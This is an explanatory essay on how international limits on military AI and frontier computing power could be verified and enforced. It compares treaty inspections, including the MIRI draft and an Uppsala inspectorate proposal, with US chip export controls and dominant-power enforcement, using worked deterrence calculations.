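# How international limits on military AI and frontier computing power can be verified and enforced

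## What is to be restrained, and what verification and enforcement do

Governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed international limits on military use of artificial intelligence and on the large concentrations of computer chips that a few companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, no treaty limits those chips, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Much of the disagreement is about whether a state would comply with a limit once it had a reason to break it.

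Restraint means a limit that a state observes on developing, holding or using a capability it could otherwise have. It does not require a treaty. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 survey of past attempts to control weapons, Lamberth and Scharre count as successes an informal arrangement on missile exports and even the unwritten restraint of the United States and the Soviet Union in deploying neutron bombs. Legal status seemed to them to matter less than reciprocity in whether a limit lasted, and to make little difference overall. In their account, states mostly kept to limits because they feared that a rival would answer a breach in kind. A rival can only answer a breach it detects, and some breaches are much easier to detect than others.

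### Chips in buildings, software in weapons

"Compute" is short for computing power, and frontier compute means the concentrations of specialised AI chips needed to train or run the most capable models at scale. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has data, algorithms or a trained model can copy and share them, but chips are physical objects. A leading model often needs thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which outsiders can detect. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to particular buyers, and inspectors can count them. A handful of firms also dominate several steps of production, including chip design and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

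A limit on compute can be set in either of two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. A limit in FLOP restricts how much computation a developer performs, while a limit in H100-equivalents restricts how much computing power it owns. A cap on ownership is easier to check, since counting chips may be enough, but a developer with fewer chips can complete the same training run by taking longer. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly an H100's rated speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days if they averaged 40% of that speed, and 2,000 of the same chips would do so in 500 days. A cap on the size of training runs would cover both cases, but checking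 it requires establishing what the chips have been doing.

Both kinds of cap loosen over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a developer could get the same result three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, which could bring it under a fixed cap. Other kinds of model may improve faster or slower. Trained models can also be leaked, as Meta's language model LLaMA was on the web forum 4chan, and using a copy takes far less compute than training the model did. Running a frontier model for millions of users, however, still requires large sites. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that chip controls can work even if some chips get through, because a buyer who smuggles in a few still has far fewer than a leading model requires.

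Military AI is a much looser category, covering everything armed forces use AI for, from planning and targeting software to weapons that select and attack targets themselves. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that autonomous weapons are defined by what they do. Once a human has activated one, it can choose a target and attack without anyone approving the strike. Drones whose remote operators make every such decision are therefore not autonomous weapons, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. Public information often doesn't show how far a human took part in a particular attack. International humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, so an attacker must still distinguish civilians from combatants, but states have no set of prohibitions written specifically for autonomous weapons.

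A "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one of the same type from the outside. An observer might see the sensors on a vehicle but learn nothing about the algorithm behind them. Lamberth and Scharre note that even if inspectors read the software and found that it complied, the owner could update it after they left, which is far quicker than building another missile or enrichment plant. The technology also comes largely from civilian industry and is likely to be widely available, so a limit would need many more signatories than the US–Soviet missile treaties did.

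Military AI and frontier compute overlap a little. General-purpose frontier models have military uses, including in cyber attacks, and a cap on frontier compute would affect those uses, but it would do almost nothing about the recognition software in a cheap drone. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, acknowledge that specialised military AI that runs on little compute probably needs a different approach.

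### Who checks, and what follows

Verification is how one party establishes whether another is keeping an agreement. The party being checked is the prover, and the party checking it is the verifier. In a mutual agreement between two states, each is both prover and verifier. The verifier may rely on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, as the Americans and Soviets did under the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, or it may send inspectors whom the prover has agreed to admit, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

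Enforcement is action to prevent, stop or punish a violation. Good verification doesn't guarantee it. Inspectors can find a hidden data centre and report it accurately, and the other parties can still decide that sanctions would do them too much harm. A powerful state can also punish a rival on weak evidence. Before any punishment, someone has to judge whether an ambiguous fact amounts to a breach, and states tend to care a good deal about who makes that judgment.

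### When a violation pays

A simple inequality ties the two together. A state that weighs costs against benefits will refrain from a violation if

chance of detection × chance that punishment follows × loss if punished > gain from the violation.

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from a violation and lose 100 if punished. If punishment always follows detection, the chance of detection must exceed 10% to deter the state. If punishment follows only 30% of the time, the chance of detection must exceed about 33%, because 0.33 × 0.3 × 100 is about 10. Weaker enforcement therefore requires better verification. If punishment follows only 10% of the time, a state that is certain to be caught still breaks even, so at or below that rate better verification alone can't deter it.

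Doubling the loss to 200 halves both thresholds if the chance of punishment stays the same. But that chance may fall if the heavier penalty also hurts the punisher.

All of these quantities are the would-be violator's own estimates. Lamberth and Scharre observe that many armed forces regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, and that belief affects the calculation whether or not it is true. A government that puts the gain at 50 will be deterred only if the chance of detection is above 50%, even when punishment is certain to follow. If the chance of punishment after detection is 30%, even certain detection would not deter it.

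The chance of detection also grows the longer a violation lasts. Suppose each year of a secret project carries an independent 10% chance of discovery. Over four years the chance rises to 34%, just enough to deter in the example with weak enforcement. This favours limits on frontier compute, because a large data centre has to stay hidden throughout its construction and use, while a forbidden software update exposes its owner for much less time. Detection also has to be fast relative to breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons a limit needs to gain what the limit denied it. If breakout takes a week and detection takes a month, the other side learns of the violation too late to prevent that gain.

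The inequality also assumes that a punished state keeps what it gained. If enforcement takes the gain away as well, the thresholds in the first example drop only slightly, from 10% to 9% and from 33% to 30%. The difference is larger for bigger gains. If a violator keeps a gain of 100 and the punishment is a loss of 100, even certain detection and punishment only cancel the gain. If it forfeits the gain and punishment is still certain, any chance of detection above 50% will deter. Other states can shut down a data centre or remove its chips, but they can't recall a trained model that its owner has already copied elsewhere. For frontier compute, deterrence therefore depends a good deal on whether violations are detected before the training run ends.

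False alarms weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If an innocent state runs a 5% risk of a wrongful finding, the chance of detecting a real violation has to rise by five percentage points, to 15% and 38% in the two cases above. Lamberth and Scharre describe how devices that continuously monitor weapons software could cause a false alarm. An army improves its software just before a conflict, the device sends an alert, and the other side assumes the worst.

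### The price of being watched

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, explained why states may resist monitoring. A state needs to see enough of its rival to know that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in an arms race or a war. The rival may therefore refuse monitoring even if it intends to keep the agreement, which makes a refusal poor evidence of cheating.

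This trade-off limits how much monitoring states will accept, because the prover fears exposure, while the deterrence inequality sets the minimum needed to push the chance of detection over the threshold. States can reach a workable agreement only if that minimum is below the limit, and weak enforcement raises the minimum. In the example above, if the chance of punishment falls from certainty to 30%, both sides must accept monitoring that is more than three times as likely to catch a violation. Some pairs of states could accept the lighter monitoring but not the heavier.

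How much a check exposes depends on what the verifier examines. From a count of chips, a rival learns how much computing power a state has, which it may have already estimated from satellite pictures. Inspecting the work done on those chips could reveal a company's methods or a government's plans, and Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the risks of governing compute. Weapons are probably the hardest case. An inspector who reads targeting software to confirm that a human must approve each strike may also learn what the sensors fail to recognise, which an enemy would like to know. Lamberth and Scharre describe a possible future solution, software checks that confirm how a program behaves without revealing its contents.

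### What exists in December 2026

The existing instruments are weak. States have voted for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and, in October 2026, for a committee text that calls for negotiations. In November the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they left its legal nature open. The United States and China have agreed to exchange views on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Of these measures, only the American export controls on advanced chips, which date from October 2022, have real force. Washington still restricts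 sales to China, though it licenses some, such as those of Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who checks? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | No; they are recommendations | Nobody | Nobody |
| CCW mandate of November 2026 | It sets no limit yet; the result may or may not bind | Nobody | Nobody |
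| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No; it provides for talks and warnings | Nobody; each side reports its own incidents | Nobody |
| US chip export controls | Yes, on companies under US law, including foreign makers that use US equipment; China has not agreed to them | The US government | The US government |

The chip controls have a verifier and an enforcer because one state acts as both, without the consent of the state the controls target. The four main positions on how limits could hold differ in large part over whether this arrangement is a model to build on or a reason to look elsewhere.

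Advocates of treaties want agreed procedures for deciding who inspects, who judges a violation and what follows from it. Advocates of dominant-power enforcement would have one strong state, or a coalition it leads, judge and punish violations, with control of the chip supply as an obvious tool. Those who rely on deterrence between rivals expect each side to hold back because the other could attack what it builds. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises one such proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on critical AI infrastructure discourages any state from trying to dominate the others through superintelligent AI. A fourth group wants each government to set its own limits and answer to no outside inspector. This is close to the position of President Trump, who, VOA reports, has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist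 regulation".

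## The case for treaties with inspections and agreed procedures

A government that stops training large models while its rivals continue gains little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause might delay progress at the frontier by about six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up. Advocates of treaties conclude that the leading states can only stop together, and that neither will stop unless it can check the other. If the United States and China each handed over only the chips they chose to declare, each would assume the other was hiding some.

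Early evidence of a violation is usually ambiguous. If a building draws far more electricity than its owner reported, it may hold a secret data centre, or the owner may have made a reporting error. Without an agreed procedure, the government that noticed must either let the matter go or act on its own suspicion, and the accused state has no accepted way to show that it complied. A procedure sets a deadline for the accused state to explain the discrepancy and gives inspectors the right to visit the site. If they find a violation, other governments can join in sanctions more easily because they have a common finding to act on, and the punished state will find it harder to portray the sanctions as aggression. In terms of the deterrence inequality, an agreed procedure should make wrongful punishment rarer and deserved punishment more likely.

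How much that is worth depends on why states break agreements in the first place.

### Mistakes and cheating

The main theory in support of procedure comes from *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993). Chayes and Chayes take it as a working assumption that states tend to comply with their treaties, though they concede that nobody can measure how well states do so overall. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to score that record. They give two main reasons why the assumption is plausible. Governments don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so officials follow a treaty by default, and any official who wants to break it has to persuade the others. States are also free not to sign, and governments bargain over the text at length, both internally and with each other, so it usually suits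 each party to some extent.

Scholars call this view the managerial school because it treats a violation as a problem to manage. It holds that calculated cheating explains only a minority of violations. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which criticises the theory, lists the causes the school gives instead: unclear treaty language, states that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and social or economic changes that governments can't control. The school's remedies are better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom use sanctions because they are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

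A compute treaty would produce many unintentional violations. A ministry may not know about 200 chips in a university basement. A company may put a training run in the wrong legal category or underestimate its size. Sanctions would be a poor response to any of these mistakes.

The theory fits AI less well in two other respects. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery can deter a violation even without sanctions, because discovery reduces what the violator gains. This holds when the gain depends on surprise, but a powerful model stays useful to its owner after everyone has learned of it. Chayes and Chayes also hold that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given its purpose. A treaty meant to keep a rough military balance can tolerate some violations, but Scher and colleagues think that even one successful violation would be a catastrophe if the purpose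 is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks.

A treaty can also fail even when every member complies with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that the members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. A FLOP limit set too high would fail the same way.

### Easy promises

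Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they reject the conclusion that enforcement doesn't matter. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that made no cuts, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect someone to break.

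The missing variable is the depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrate it with two states that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain more from a deeper agreed cut, but the temptation to cheat while the other state complies grows faster than the gain from keeping the treaty. The only punishment in the model is that the victim stops cooperating, either temporarily or permanently. Two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5% cut. The threat of permanent punishment supports a cut of about 37%, the deepest that this kind of threat can support. These numbers depend on the payoffs the example assumes and can't be carried over to chips, but the general result that deeper agreements need heavier punishment can be.

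A serious limit on frontier compute would require states to depart far from what they would otherwise do. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Good compliance with treaties that required little is therefore almost no evidence of whether states would comply with this one. The managerial school is probably right about the university basement, but Downs and colleagues have the better argument about a secret state project, where the expected gain could be enormous. Those enforcing a treaty would face both kinds of case, often without knowing at first which kind they were dealing with.

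### A complete draft

Most proposals state only principles, but Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States drafted fifteen treaty articles with numbers and deadlines. They describe the numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, runs the agreement, and both must consent to every active decision. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council tracks chips and coordinates checks, and either Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the Body's director can tighten a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join, and they can debate when the Council invites them, but they have no vote.

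The central rule bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of models that existed before the agreement has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits, a developer must hand over its code, give access to its data and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The inspectors check, among other things, that the run uses only methods on an approved list. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

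A second rule bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together, or in one network, outside a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, a developer using them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored band begins, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins.

States have 120 days to find their larger clusters and register them, chip by chip where possible, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Big data centres can keep their locations and owners, but smaller clusters may have to move. If inspectors can't establish what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off.

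Fixed caps loosen as training methods improve, so neither rule would last without a third that limits research. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold fall each year in the computing power needed to train a given model. At that rate, a model that now requires the 10^24 ceiling would in four years require little more than the level at which checking begins. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training spread across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. It does not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

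The paper puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to make this conceivable. It also acknowledges that a handful of people pursuing a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers. This looks like the weakest part of the design, because ideas are much harder to count than chips, and the limits on chips hold over time only if the limits on ideas also hold.

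The draft sets out increasingly severe responses to violations. The Council can order more monitoring, demand that a state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The most severe responses are "Protective Actions", which any party may take against a state or group if it has credible evidence of forbidden development. They include sabotage by cyber attack, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, a state should first try trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise in advance not to retaliate.

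A state that withdraws from the treaty must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Even after leaving, it remains a legitimate target if it works towards superintelligence.

### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for this agreement does not exist. They expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk, but that is more a hope than a forecast. For the meantime, they sketch a gradual path, which they call hypothetical. It starts with a joint declaration and shared information about AI, then moves to secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs, and only then to binding limits. The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026 would fit near the beginning of this path.

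They also accept that the agreement risks authoritarian abuse, since it centralises chips and monitors both training and researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument persuades only those who think superintelligence will probably come fairly soon. Anyone who doubts that is weighing a speculative danger against a definite one, a government register that tracks scientists' job changes.

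Breakout time is also a problem, because the draft lets existing chips keep running old models so that people can go on benefiting from them. A state that openly abandoned the agreement could return those chips to training, and by the drafters' figures a site with 100,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. The drafters chose that ceiling to leave a margin of safety, and a run a thousand times larger would take the same site about 117 days. How long other states would have to respond depends on where between those two sizes training becomes dangerous, which nobody knows. Destroying the chips and the factories might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but the drafters decided that this wasn't clearly worth the loss.

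The whole scheme is designed to monitor training. It rests on a judgment, made in August 2025, that running existing models could do little to advance AI research. Each new generation of models puts that judgment in doubt again. If it stops being true, inspectors would also have to check what models are being used for, which, according to the paper, would probably be far harder.

### Inspections without an accuser

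*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari that Uppsala University published in June 2026, proposes a different kind of body. It draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in 47% of cases, about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. This is partly because hundreds of states can't easily arrange to inspect one another. Findings from a neutral staff are also harder to dismiss as political.

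By that measure the MIRI draft is an odd mixture, because it is a treaty for the whole world but two members keep control of the decisive inspections. The figures count what negotiators wrote into treaties, not what worked, so they don't prove the draft wrong. States may also have chosen institutional inspectors mainly for promises that were easy to keep.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on two existing bodies. Its institutional form, including its dealings with industry, would follow that of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its continuous monitoring would follow the example of the organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty, which has a network of 337 monitoring facilities. The new network would gather data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any measurements companies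 volunteer. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when a state asked or something looked wrong.

The most original element is an automatic trigger for inspections. If the network detects a large enough anomaly in computing activity, an inspection follows without any government having to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have been unwilling to demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspected sites, when a great power backed the suspected state.

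Agreed procedures can also make false alarms less damaging. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 sites, one of which hides a violation. If the trigger has a 90% chance of detecting the violation in a given year and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the other sites, it will produce about ten false alarms a year and, in most years, one real one. Ten formal accusations against innocent states would quickly damage relations, but ten automatic inspections might not if everyone had learned to expect them. The false alarm rate still has to stay low, because a 3% rate would lead to about thirty needless inspections a year, and the MIRI draft allows only twenty challenge inspections in any one country.

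The authors admit that chemical weapons are an imperfect precedent. Sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge what a capability could be used for. Inspectors at existing agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes within 6 to 24 months, so inspection rules would need constant revision. The authors deliberately leave aside whether the United States and China would agree to any of this.

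In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. She looked for an AI equivalent of each and asked how hard it would be to introduce. In her account, the agency's strength is that it compares what a state declares with what inspectors collect and with outside information, so a false declaration has to be consistent with both to go undetected.

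Krawec discusses three tools in detail. The easiest to copy is a database of public material, which the agency updates twice a day and its analysts check by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. She gives voluntary reporting a middling rating because it depends on companies' goodwill. She gives a complete inventory of the hardware in each data centre a low rating because no existing authority could demand one.

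These ratings are almost the reverse of what a treaty would need. A public database helps, but a state won't announce a secret project. The register of chips in the MIRI draft is essentially the inventory that Krawec rates lowest. Her low rating reflects the absence of an authority that a treaty would set up, so it isn't really an objection to a treaty. But it does mean that the tools available now can't show in advance that the important ones would work.

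### Following one suspicion

Suppose American satellites detect an unusual heat pattern at an aluminium smelter in China, and analysts suspect that the smelter hides 10,000 undeclared chips.

| Step | MIRI draft | Who can block it? | Uppsala inspectorate | Who can block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | US intelligence notices the heat | China, by hiding the site in breach of its promise | The monitoring network registers an anomaly | States and companies that withhold data |
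| Explanation | China must acknowledge the concern in 36 hours and clarify within five days | China, by answering evasively | The proposal sets no procedure | Undecided |
| Inspection | The Council approves it; China must give access within 24 hours | China or the US, by veto | It follows automatically | China, by refusing entry |
| Finding | The Council determines that there was a violation | China or the US, by veto | Inspectors report; who rules on the breach is open | Undecided |
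| Sanctions | The Council calls for them; states may also impose their own | China or the US can veto the joint call | Undecided; on the chemical-weapons model, members could recommend them and turn to the UN | Any permanent member, if the case goes to the Security Council |
| Force | The US may act alone on credible evidence | Nobody beforehand; the Council reviews it later | None proposed | Not applicable |

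Under the MIRI draft, the United States tells China of its concern and informs the Council. Suppose China answers on the fifth day that the smelter has a new furnace. The United States then asks for a challenge inspection, which needs consensus. The draft doesn't exclude the suspected country from the vote, so China can refuse. Even if China consents, the individual inspectors need its approval, and if they find chips, it can still prevent the Council from declaring a violation. Each judgment the United States needs therefore requires China's agreement, and the positions would reverse if China suspected the United States.

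The veto has the opposite effect at declared sites, where either power can stop a large training run by withholding its inspector's approval. If the two powers disagree, the chips at a declared site stay idle, while those at an undeclared site keep running. The draft is therefore strictest with a state that has been honest about where its chips are.

The Americans would still learn something from a Chinese refusal. States have innocent reasons to resist monitoring, as Coe and Vaynman argued, but a state that had already accepted short-notice inspections by treaty would find it harder to cite them. The refusal might persuade allies to join in sanctions. If it didn't, the United States could still use its right to take Protective Actions. The Council would review a strike afterwards, and the Americans could veto any finding that it was unjustified. China has promised not to retaliate, though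 it is hard to imagine a nuclear power keeping that promise after an attack on its territory. So between the two Council members, the agreed procedure ends in a threat of force that neither has to submit to anyone else's judgment, which is very close to ordinary deterrence.

A smaller state has no veto, so it can avoid an inspection only if the United States or China protects it. If both agree to the inspection, inspectors can be at the site a day after the Council calls for it.

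In the Uppsala design, an anomaly above an agreed level triggers an inspection without a vote. States would have fought over inspections earlier, when they set that level. China could then stop an inspection only by refusing to admit the inspectors, which is a public act and a clearer breach than voting against an inspection. But the proposal doesn't say who punishes a state after a damning report. Scher and colleagues note that under the Chemical Weapons Convention the executive council can recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. China and the United States each have a veto in the Security Council. An automatic inspection could therefore establish the facts about the smelter quite quickly without making it easier for the other states to agree on a response.

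The two designs could be combined, with automatic inspections followed by MIRI's escalating penalties. A state would then have better evidence when deciding whether to use force, but it would still make that decision itself.

The speed of the procedure also affects which runs inspectors can stop. Even with full cooperation, the MIRI procedure takes six days plus the Council's deliberations if China uses all its time to reply. Ten thousand H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, so inspectors would arrive too late to stop a run of that size. The same chips would need about four months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could still stop it after a week or two of procedure.

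One way around both the vetoes and the delay is to use hardware to stop the run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call their version a "pause button". It combines chips that enforce a FLOP limit or need a licence to run with a worldwide registry of chips, checks on buyers, and controls on exports and production. They compare it to income tax, where employers deduct tax before paying wages, so the authorities have little to recover later and audits catch most of the rest. Similarly, chips that block oversized runs would leave fewer violations to judge or punish.

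Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that the technology is ready or that governments want it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state, and they know of no significant recent progress. Even with perfect controls, somebody would have to issue the licences. If the chips needed approval from both Washington and Beijing, either could shut down the other's data centres during a dispute unrelated to AI. If only one government controlled the licences, the other would have to trust it not to do this.

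## The case for enforcement by a dominant power

In the smelter example, the United States needed China's agreement to inspect the site, declare a violation and call for joint sanctions. It can stop selling China chips, or press other countries to withhold chipmaking machines, without that agreement. It could act on intelligence it would never show a foreign inspector. It could also resume sales once it was satisfied, and sell more to governments that behaved as it wished.

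In the deterrence inequality, this freedom raises the chance that punishment follows detection. Suppose five governments must all agree to punish a violation, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing. The chance of punishment is then about 33%, compared with 80% if one government decides alone. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, the chance of detection needed to deter a violation is 31% with five governments and 12.5% with one. Real governments influence one another, which would narrow the gap.

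Refusing to supply chips also makes a violation harder to carry out. The smelter's 10,000 chips would take about four months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, but a state that could obtain only 1,000 would need more than three years. If the risk of discovery is 10% each year, the chance of discovery before the run ends rises from about 3% to about 29%, though a smaller site is easier to hide. Because new chips soon outperform old ones, buyers need replacements every few years, so the supplier can punish them repeatedly without using force.

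### One state that pays for order

The general argument is older than AI. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabilising country would have kept its market open to other countries' surplus goods, lent abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplied cash in a banking panic.

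International order benefits every country, including those that pay nothing to maintain it. Suppose order costs 100 to maintain and is worth 200 to the world. A country that receives 60% of the benefit gains 120, so it will pay the whole cost itself if it has to. If ten equal countries gain 20 each, none will pay the whole cost alone, and each would like the other nine to pay. Hegemonic stability theory, as political scientists call it, therefore holds that an open and orderly international system needs one state strong enough to maintain it.

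Robert Gilpin gave a less generous account of the strong state in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that the leading state writes rules that serve its own interests, and that others follow them because of its power and prestige and because they get something in return. Over time, the costs of dominance grow, and wealth and technology spread to other countries. A rising state then demands different rules, and in the past a major war has often settled the dispute. Under Kindleberger's theory, the United States would protect everyone from dangerous AI models at its own expense, whereas under Gilpin's it would be expected to write rules that keep it ahead.

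In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that American power had helped build the main economic institutions after 1945, but he argued that they could outlast it. Institutions are much harder to create than to maintain. Members can use them to see what the others are doing and to reach new bargains more easily, and a state that cheats damages its reputation in later dealings. Members who share interests therefore have reasons to maintain the institutions even after the founder weakens.

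For AI, this suggests that a dominant power should use its control of chips while it lasts to set up registers and inspections that others would later want to keep. But Keohane was writing mainly about rich market economies with much in common, and the United States and China have less. His argument also doesn't apply to every arrangement. An inspectorate that tells every member what its rivals are doing might survive the loss of American control over chips, but a licensing office that answers only to Washington gives other countries little reason to keep dealing with it once they can buy chips elsewhere.

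### How Washington can refuse a chip made in Taiwan

Sastry and colleagues count chip design, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, fabrication and the production of high-bandwidth memory among the steps that a few companies dominate. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

| Step | Leading companies | Main location | American hold |
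|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | The companies need American licences to export |
| EUV lithography | ASML, the only maker of the machines | Netherlands | The machines contain American technology; the Dutch government also controls exports |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | The factories rely on American tools and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | The factories rely on American tools; US rules have covered this memory since December 2024 |

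A licence requirement makes a sale illegal unless an official permits it. The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, and names the product, the buyer and the intended use. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its performance, its destination and sometimes the buyer, because the bureau restricts some organisations by name on its "Entity List". Officials can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, from October 2022, successive American rules changed the performance thresholds, covered more chip-making tools and added many more Chinese companies to the list.

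Licences for goods leaving the United States would achieve little on their own, since factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law can also cover goods made abroad if they are made directly with certain American technology, software or equipment. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, whose factory uses American machines. If the chip is powerful enough and its destination is China, TSMC needs an American licence, even though neither company is American and the chip never enters the United States.

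If TSMC ignored the rule, the United States could fine the company and forbid others to supply it with American tools, parts and software. The rule works because TSMC needs those supplies more than it needs the Chinese customer. In 2020 the United States applied a version of the rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips.

The rule also gives Washington bargaining power. When Washington extended it to more chip-making equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls. An ally can therefore keep its exporters free of American licensing by imposing comparable restrictions.

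The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, was the most elaborate attempt to make access to advanced chips depend on conduct. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* explains that the framework sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while adversaries could buy none. According to the White House at the time, the general cap for a middle-tier country was about 50,000 chips, or twice that if its government signed an agreement to align its export controls and security rules with American ones. Companies that met security standards could obtain more. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

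Its conditions mostly concerned smuggling and data-centre security. A licence could equally require a buyer to admit inspectors, register its chips or keep its training runs below a FLOP limit. Licensing could therefore enforce restraint, provided the government issuing the licences wanted it.

### Advantage or restraint

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the idea in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, its adversaries would be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world" (quoted in the Cairo Review).

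Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, sets out some of the terms for such a coalition. Members would share chips and machinery freely, defend one another against hostile AI, and reject the use of AI for repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies, then admit other countries willing to meet its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, which explains why he emphasizes staying ahead.

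Amodei's proposal includes some restraint. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Governments could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and coalition members would coordinate their rules. But the proposal does not cap the size of a training run or the number of chips a member may own. Amodei leaves such caps for later, writing that much stricter measures may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

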